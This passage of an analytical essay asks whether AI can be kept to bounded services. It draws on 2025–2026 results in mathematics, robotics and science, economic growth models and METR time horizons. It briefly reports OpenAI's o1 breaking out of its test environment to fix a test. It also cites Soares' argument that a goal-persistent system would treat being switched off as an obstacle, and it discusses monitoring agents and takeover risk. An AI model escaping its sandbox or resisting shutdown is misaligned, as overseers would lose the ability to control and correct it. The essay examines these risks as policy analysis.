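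This answers the worry about delay better than the worry about quality. Suppose a manager overrides ten of every hundred recommendations from an AI system. If the system would have been right in eight of those ten cases and the manager is right in five, the company makes three extra mistakes. But many strategic decisions, unlike a chess game, have no single agreed aim. No system can calculate whether a company should choose a cheaper product or a cleaner river until somebody has decided how much each is worth. People should therefore keep the final say longer on decisions where they disagree about aims than on those where everyone accepts a simple score such as profit.

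Drexler predicted that senior people will keep their authority, but he allowed that more powerful people might lose trust in them and remove them. Shareholders could do this if their company is losing money to an automated rival.

### Mathematics, robots and proteins

In olympiad mathematics, specialized systems led general ones for about a year. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental general model from OpenAI each scored 35, working from the problems as ordinarily worded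 and within the contestants' time limits.

General models have since gone far beyond olympiad problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level problems, and set records in software engineering, web browsing and professional work. But these mathematics tests were all series of bounded tasks, and the general models overtook the specialists at them without needing an open-ended goal.

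The change in robot control took only months. Dedicated systems, known as policies, turn camera images and an instruction into movements, but they typically need demonstrations of each task. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) used no demonstrations. They applied a framework built for coding agents to robots unchanged, so that a general model could correct its movements by trial and revision, as it does when fixing software.

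In July 2026, general models were still poor at controlling robots directly. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), general models steering a simulated arm through kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, completed between 0 and 5.5% of attempts. They did far better when supervising a dedicated policy, but overall the policy did better still without a supervisor. The strongest general models helped only on tasks that the policy could not do alone.

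By October, general models were ahead of dedicated policies in some respects. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports results from RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tests. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% overall and GPT-6 Astra scored 75.99%. General models easily beat dedicated policies at following instructions and at spatial understanding. But all four general models lost to a dedicated policy called Paimon at more complicated handling of objects, such as opening doors and pouring.

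In the same month, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*. When the model turned camera images into movements itself, it picked out the right object in 90% of attempts, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. When it could only choose ready-made movements from text descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at an easier version of the task. This fits Shah's argument about designed parts, since text descriptions leave out much of what the model could use.

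In November, Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked two general language models above every dedicated policy in an index that combines many robot tests. Nine of the ten highest-ranked systems were less than three months old. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports on a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The test measures how well a general model can learn a task from a little practice.

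Dedicated systems are still faster and cheaper for much of this work. Berman and colleagues estimated that controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, while general models could give at most one every two and a half seconds. They paused the simulation while the models worked, which is impossible with a real robot. Toropov's runs cost about $5 each, so 20 such jobs a day would cost a household about $100. Playground found that robots were still slow, that the smartest systems cost the most and that most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

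Specialised systems still lead in predicting protein structure. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In an international contest in 2020, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. It has only about 93 million parameters, and its design uses facts about geometry and about how related proteins evolve. There is little reason for a general language model to write out the positions of thousands of atoms when it can run a program like this instead. Similarly, Biomni, a Stanford system described in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, uses a language model to direct 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

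Judging by the three fields, specialist systems last longest when a job is done often, needs very fast responses or produces something unlike text. They have lost ground quickly in work that depends on understanding an instruction or an unfamiliar situation.

### How far agents have spread

Companies have been slower to adopt agents than developers have been to improve them. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025, 23% of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of AI agents in at least one business function, and another 39% said theirs had begun to experiment. In any single function, such as marketing or finance, no more than 10% were expanding their use. Most of the models in the robot tests did not exist then, so the figures are probably higher now.

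*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in early 2026, shows that as people get used to an agent, they tend to stop approving each action and watch for problems instead. New users of Anthropic's coding tool let Claude work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

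Ngo was therefore right that people stop approving steps when approval mostly adds delay, and Drexler was right that people have so far continued to choose the goals. A programmer who no longer approves each edit still decides what to build. Neither set of figures measures how often anyone gives an agent an open-ended goal.

### Attempts to stay on the bounded side

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a highly capable system that isn't an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, calls it "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories that could explain the available data. Another would answer questions by weighing those theories, and attach a probability to each answer. The system would have no goals in the world, and developers would train it to give accurate probabilities whether or not people like the answers. The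 paper presents a design and a research plan, not a finished system. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in initial funding, to develop Scientist AI.

Gwern's argument applies more directly to Scientist AI than to most services, because a system that can't act has to learn from data that others have chosen. Scientist AI could recommend experiments for people to run, which would give it some of the benefit of choosing its own data, but more slowly.

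Bengio also proposes using Scientist AI to guard other companies' agents. An agent would submit an action, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if the chance was below a limit. The limit would have to cover more than single actions. If it is one in 100,000 per action, and an agent takes 10,000 actions a day that each fall just below it, the chance of serious harm is nearly 10% a day.

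In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes an industry-wide rule. Developers could build systems that are highly autonomous, general or intelligent, or any two of these, but should not combine all three. A self-driving car can be autonomous and skilled because it only drives, and a chatbot can be general and intelligent if it leaves the acting to people. This is a policy proposal, so there is no product to test. It would limit training a model to 10²⁷ operations and running one to 10²⁰ operations a second. It would also impose strict liability on systems that combine all three properties, so their developers would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Leading coding agents already come close to combining all three.

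Microsoft has chosen bounded systems as a business strategy. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a programme to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems with limited autonomy that surpass people in particular domains, such as medicine and clean energy. Earlier that year the company had presented MAI-DxO, which makes diagnoses by having a language model play a panel of five doctors. It correctly diagnosed 85.5% of a set of difficult published cases. Twenty-one practising physicians averaged about 20%, though they were not allowed to look anything up or consult colleagues.

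MAI-DxO fits Drexler's description of a bounded service with broad knowledge, but it got its best result with o3, a general model from OpenAI. In June 2026 Microsoft's AI division released seven models it had trained from scratch, including one for programming and one for general reasoning. Microsoft can limit each product to a domain, but the underlying models are general, so it depends on rules such as those in its draft code of conduct to keep them within that domain.

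### What would stop a competitor

A company that limits its own systems still has to compete with companies that don't. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are deliberately building agents because users want them and investors are excited. It also argues that developers will get some agency even without trying to, because training on harder problems rewards initiative. Its examples include a case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to repair a broken test.

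Cost will keep some companies using bounded services. A company doesn't need a general agent to read tax forms if a small model does it as well for a hundredth of the price. This applies only where the bounded service is as good, and the robot results show how quickly it can fall behind.

Liability could discourage companies from using open-ended agents, but less so when a company couldn't pay for all the damage an agent might cause. Suppose an agent would earn a company $10 million a year more than bounded services would, with a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion in damage to others. The expected damage is $50 million a year, so a company that had to pay all of it would stay with the services. But a company with only $500 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $5 million a year. It would choose the agent, unless the law also required insurance for the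 full amount.

Limits on computation are easier to check than limits on a system's purpose, because large data centres are hard to hide. But Drexler expects computation limits to become less effective as training gets cheaper and orchestrators combine many small models. Each model could be below Aguirre's training limit even if the whole system were autonomous, general and highly intelligent.

Drexler thought people would probably build general agents unless somebody actively prevented it. He hoped that advanced services would arrive first and give defenders time to prepare. In the discussion below Shah's summary, Dai asked where that time would come from, since somebody could connect the services into an agent as soon as they existed. Shah suggested that Drexler would expect such an agent to be little more capable than the services everyone else had, so its owner could not use it to take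 over the world. Dai replied that the world would then not need the special preparations Drexler described.

Developments since 2019 support Dai on the timing. The same general models now run both services and agents, so a company that has a service can usually build an agent by adding tools, memory and permissions. Defenders may still have better resources than whoever builds a dangerous agent, but they can't count on a long period in which only the services exist.

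## Whether bounded tasks are enough for transformative effects

If developers kept every AI system to bounded tasks, the economy might still change as much as it did in the industrial revolution, or it might change little. The outcome depends on which tasks people need done to transform an economy or a science, and how many of these they can hand over with limits. A company can hand over its tax forms this way, but its owners would find it much harder to specify in advance what "run the company well for the next twenty years" should produce.

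### What the last few tasks are worth

Economists who study automation often treat output as the result of many tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, the scarcest task sets the limit, so a factory with engines for three cars and wheels for ten makes three cars. At σ = 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task would make output unlimited. Between 0 and 1, tasks are "weak links" because output stays finite until every task improves.

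Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, worked out what happens if machines do some tasks in unlimited quantity and nothing else changes. Output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the automated tasks' share of total costs. If all tasks have the same weight and cost the same, s is also the fraction of tasks that are automated. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the gain is 1/(1 − s), as in Amdahl's law. If a product takes 100 hours of work and machines eliminate 90 of them, ten hours remain, and the firm can make ten times as many units.

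| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 37 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | about 1,300 times | 1,000,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 0.61, a value from the research group Epoch AI, and reports that comparable growth models use 0.5 to 0.67. With 90% of tasks automated, the gain is 2.7 times if σ is 0.3 and 37 times if it is 0.61. An economy growing by 2% a year, roughly the historical American rate, would take about 50 years to achieve the smaller gain and about 180 to achieve the larger. Nobody has been able to measure σ in an economy where machines do nearly everything.

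Automating today's obvious candidates would have modest effects. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so unlimited software would add about 2% at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that automating cognitive work worth a third of the economy would add 50% at σ = 0.5 and less than 20% at σ = 0.3. Jones often points out that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person using it is nowhere near 100 million times as productive (Conversable Economist, *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

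The formula leaves out displaced workers moving to other tasks. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as anyone else, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be squared, so automating half the tasks would raise output fourfold and automating 90% would raise it a hundredfold. Many programmers would not make good nurses or electricians, so the real gain should be smaller than this, but over a few decades the simple formula probably still understates it.

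Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines for the tasks already automated would not have helped much, because the other tasks would have held output back. In a simulation where AI continues past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, machines improve throughout the economy as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and explodes around 2060, but it explodes only once machines have taken over the last task. If people have to keep 3% of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work.

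These simulations depend on a history of automation that Jones and Tonetti obtained by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace was half ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than workers falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that the fastest scenario has growth of 13% in 2040, but predicts at least 30% because automation will come sooner. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

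This arithmetic is the same whether a service or a general agent does a task. Suppose bounded services can do 90% of tasks, and the other 10%, such as running firms and choosing research directions, need either a person or an open-ended agent. At σ = 0.5, the services alone raise output tenfold, which most people would call transformative. But an agent that could do 90% of the remaining tasks would raise output tenfold again. So bounded services could be enough for a transformation, and companies would still have a very strong incentive to build something less bounded.

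### Science as a series of bounded problems

Science is the most important case, because new ideas make machines better at everything else. In 2021 Karnofsky used the name PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") for AI that could automate the human work needed to speed up science. He thought that something narrower than artificial general intelligence might be enough. A process can consist of many systems, so the idea doesn't require a single agent with a goal of its own.

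Several results from 2026 show how much AI can achieve on bounded problems. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite, when the flow starts out smooth. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about a century of work for one agent if all of them worked throughout. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can break down without an outside force. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing about the pair's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. The dispute matters for judging how much the agents did alone, because choosing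 a promising method is a part of research that no computer can check.

In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about a standard logic problem called 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, a program has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the values. The hypothesis was that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of values. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that takes less than exponential time, and reports that an internal Claude model found the core of it with no human input. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

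In the third, more practical result, Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to repair bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took experts 20 person-years to verify. The new proofs cover less than that comparison may suggest. For example, one rules out memory errors in single-threaded test programs, for inputs up to a set size.

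In all three cases, people could state in advance what would count as success, and a computer could check the answer. General models working as agents solved these narrow tasks, and much the same models write business plans and steer robots. The results therefore support Drexler's view that bounded tasks can produce major advances, but not the idea that the systems doing such tasks will be unable to do anything else.

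### Waiting for experiments

Most science has no proof checker. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing.

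Testing capacity can be the weak link in a laboratory. Suppose a laboratory can test ten compounds a year, and one in ten works. If AI raises the number of candidates from 20 to 1,000, the laboratory still tests ten and finds one that works. If AI also picks better candidates, so that three in ten work, the laboratory finds three. Even with perfect selection it could find only ten a year, and finding more would require more laboratories or faster experiments.

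Slow experiments are a reason to expect less from any kind of AI, not just from bounded services. Testing a compound is about as bounded as a task can be, and a five-year trial takes just as long whether a bounded service or a general agent designed it.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a related argument against the belief that a company could automate AI research and soon afterwards have an AI that is better than people at everything. It argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. The internet holds a huge amount of finished code, so a model can learn programming from examples. For most other work, such as closing an investment round or negotiating with an armed group, it holds only descriptions and advice. Learning from these is like training a chess program on chess commentary instead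 of games.

Reed considers two ways around the problem. A model could learn more from each example, but that doesn't help when there are no examples. Or a company could simulate the work, but the automated researchers would need a way to tell whether performance in the simulation carries over to the real world. Even in programming, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one standard test. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Some information doesn't exist until a product reaches the market, because it consists of choices that customers haven't yet made. Reed concludes that models will have to learn most skills through slow and expensive use in the real economy.

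Reed admits that parts of the argument are a guess, and some evidence since May goes against it. General models learned to control robots within months, with little practice on each task. Research is also getting faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's study of Anthropic as showing that AI has already at least doubled the company's pace of progress, and says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But faster progress on tasks that companies can measure doesn't settle Reed's question of whether the gains carry over to tasks they can't.

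If Reed is right, AI will spread through the economy one field at a time, but this may not help the services model. The practice that Reed thinks models need comes from results such as sales, election victories and profits, which arrive months or years after the work. Training a system on such results rewards it for its long-term influence on the world, which removes the time limit that made the task bounded.

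### Whether hard science needs a general planner

The argument so far assumes that people can use AI to do science as bounded tasks without the systems becoming dangerous planners. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in a written exchange in 2021. Ngo noted that researchers once thought chess would require something like human reasoning, but a program that was useless for anything else mastered it. The same happened with Go and protein folding. Ngo expected this pattern to continue until after AI had surpassed people at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

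Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, before the catastrophe he expected AI to cause. He did not accept that such a system could design nanomachinery, molecular machines that tiny protein-built factories could make. He called the two "legitimately different orders of problem", and did not think it was a coincidence that only the harder one offered a way to change the world decisively.

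This stemmed from a disagreement about what general intelligence is. Ngo saw a continuous range from memorising patterns to understanding the world, because a system that has to store more and more patterns does better by representing what produces them. Ngo understood Yudkowsky to believe that there is a sharp transition somewhere in that range, and that the gap between chimpanzees and people is the main evidence for it. Ngo replied that human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and that evolution had little time to produce a new way of thinking. Ngo attributed most of the gap to what evolution selected for. Chimpanzees had no culture to build on, so nothing pushed their intelligence towards inventing technology.

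Ngo thought intelligence has to be directed at a skill before it produces that skill, so a system trained on chemistry problems won't automatically become good at manipulating governments. Yudkowsky thought a system that can do the hardest chemistry has the machinery for nearly everything else. Ngo therefore separated training on bounded tasks from open-ended training in rich environments, and thought most of the danger came from open-ended training. He also thought such training was a long way off, because feedback from the real world is slow and good artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky doubted that the need for environments would delay progress, since posing a hard problem is usually easier than solving it.

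The mathematical results of 2026 don't show whether Ngo or Yudkowsky is right, because both had allowed for AI that proves very hard theorems. Ngo's forecast about the order of events has held up well. But he also expected systems that were far from general, like chess programs, to prove such theorems, and the models that now do so are far more general. The harder half of the dispute remains open because no AI system has yet produced anything like Yudkowsky's nanomachinery.

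### Long tasks and wanting

Some work is hard to define as a bounded task because it lasts a long time and its course is hard to predict. A research programme may run for fifteen years, and the researchers may abandon its original question in the third. A firm has no natural end, and its owners may disagree about what counts as doing well. People can divide some of this work into shorter jobs, but much of it doesn't divide cleanly.

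In 2023 Nate Soares argued that a system able to do such work will behave as if it wants things. He meant this only as a description of behaviour. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long tasks in a complicated world keep going wrong, so a system can finish them only if it keeps returning to its target after each setback. Soares thought that this was nearly the same thing as wanting. He added, with less argument, that the target need not be the one its developers intended, much as people evolved to spread their genes and then invented birth control. An attempt to switch off such a system would be another obstacle to reaching its target.

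The first claim is convincing for the duration of the task, but it doesn't follow that the persistence continues afterwards. A coding agent can work around one failed test after another for two hours and then stop, as its operator wants. However, a time limit is less reassuring the longer the task lasts, and a limit of ten years provides little reassurance.

It therefore matters how long a task AI systems can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR gives a model a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It describes the difficulty of the work rather than the model's working time, since models usually finish several times faster than people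 do. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

The horizons have grown very quickly. In January 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Cotra had predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) judged that forecast too low in March, when the next version, Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours. The 12-hour estimate was very rough, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In November METR published new results that include much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can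 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would be able to finish tasks that take a working year in about 20 months.

There are several reasons not to read that as a date for the automated company. One is reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. Another is that multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differed in difficulty for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore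 much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

A more basic reason is that METR's original tasks were bounded. They were self-contained, came with clear instructions and had success criteria that a program could score. The older trend shows models completing longer bounded tasks, but it can't show much about work whose success nobody can define. METR warns that most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score, and that models do worse on messier tasks.

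Newer tests support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two strongest public ones, real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

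The companies' own data may show an even wider gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside the companies. For the same models at 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is indirect, because Naam estimated the METR figures from a different index instead of using METR's measurements. Still, the direction agrees with the other evidence. AI has advanced fastest on long tasks with a clear finish and does worst on tasks that are hard to bound.

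For now, people still do most of the work that would call for an open-ended agent. This fits Drexler's picture, in which services do the bounded tasks and people handle strategy. In the growth model, it also makes people the weak link, so a company would gain more from replacing people as the other tasks improve.

### Which services arrive first

Bounded tasks could transform an economy and still leave it unsafe if the tasks that create danger become possible before the tasks that protect against it. Drexler hopes that services will give defenders time to prepare for general agents, but that depends on services being able to do protective work early.

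Shah listed some protective services people might want, such as predicting how disruptive a new technology will be, pointing out a decision-maker's blind spots, or checking whether a plan closes off options that people may later need. Wei Dai asked how anyone would build a service that predicts disruption. There are few historical examples to train on, and they may not carry over to new technologies in new social conditions. A narrow system would probably miss the consequences that nobody had seen before. A general reasoner might catch them, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many of the risky technologies it was supposed to assess. Shah had no detailed answer but hoped that people could break such questions into smaller ones that simpler systems can handle.

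Dai worried that the services most important for safety may depend on nearly all the others, and so appear late or never. Many dangerous services, such as a program that designs a toxin, need only solve a technical problem with a measurable target. There is no such target for deciding whether the world is ready for a new kind of biology. For this reason, Dai suspected that the services model was quite unsafe and hard to make safe. But Dai thought the order in which services would probably arrive was very hard to work out far in advance, so any forecast of whether they would be safe should carry wide margins of error until very late.

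The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The proofs for 123 software libraries are protective work, and they came early because a computer can check them. The same is true of finding and repairing bugs, although a service that finds bugs can also help an attacker. But designing tests for AI systems is among the most important protective tasks, and it is the one where METR's staff found nothing useful. Dai's argument therefore seems to hold only for protective work that takes judgement. The dividing line is whether somebody can check the result, and this is probably easy for dangerous tasks more often than for protective ones.

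Yudkowsky posed a similar challenge to Ngo in 2021, asking what restricted set of questions an AI could answer that would be enough to save the world without requiring dangerous general abilities. Verified software is an obvious candidate, but it would not stop someone from using a laboratory to cause harm.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. An economy has to automate nearly all its tasks before growth takes off, whereas an attacker who uses AI to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory needs to damage only one link. If a country depends on 100 such systems, and each independently has a 99% chance of withstanding a year of attacks, the chance that all of them do is about 37%. A single bounded service that is very good at attacking may therefore be enough to cause a disaster unless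 defensive services protect every system.
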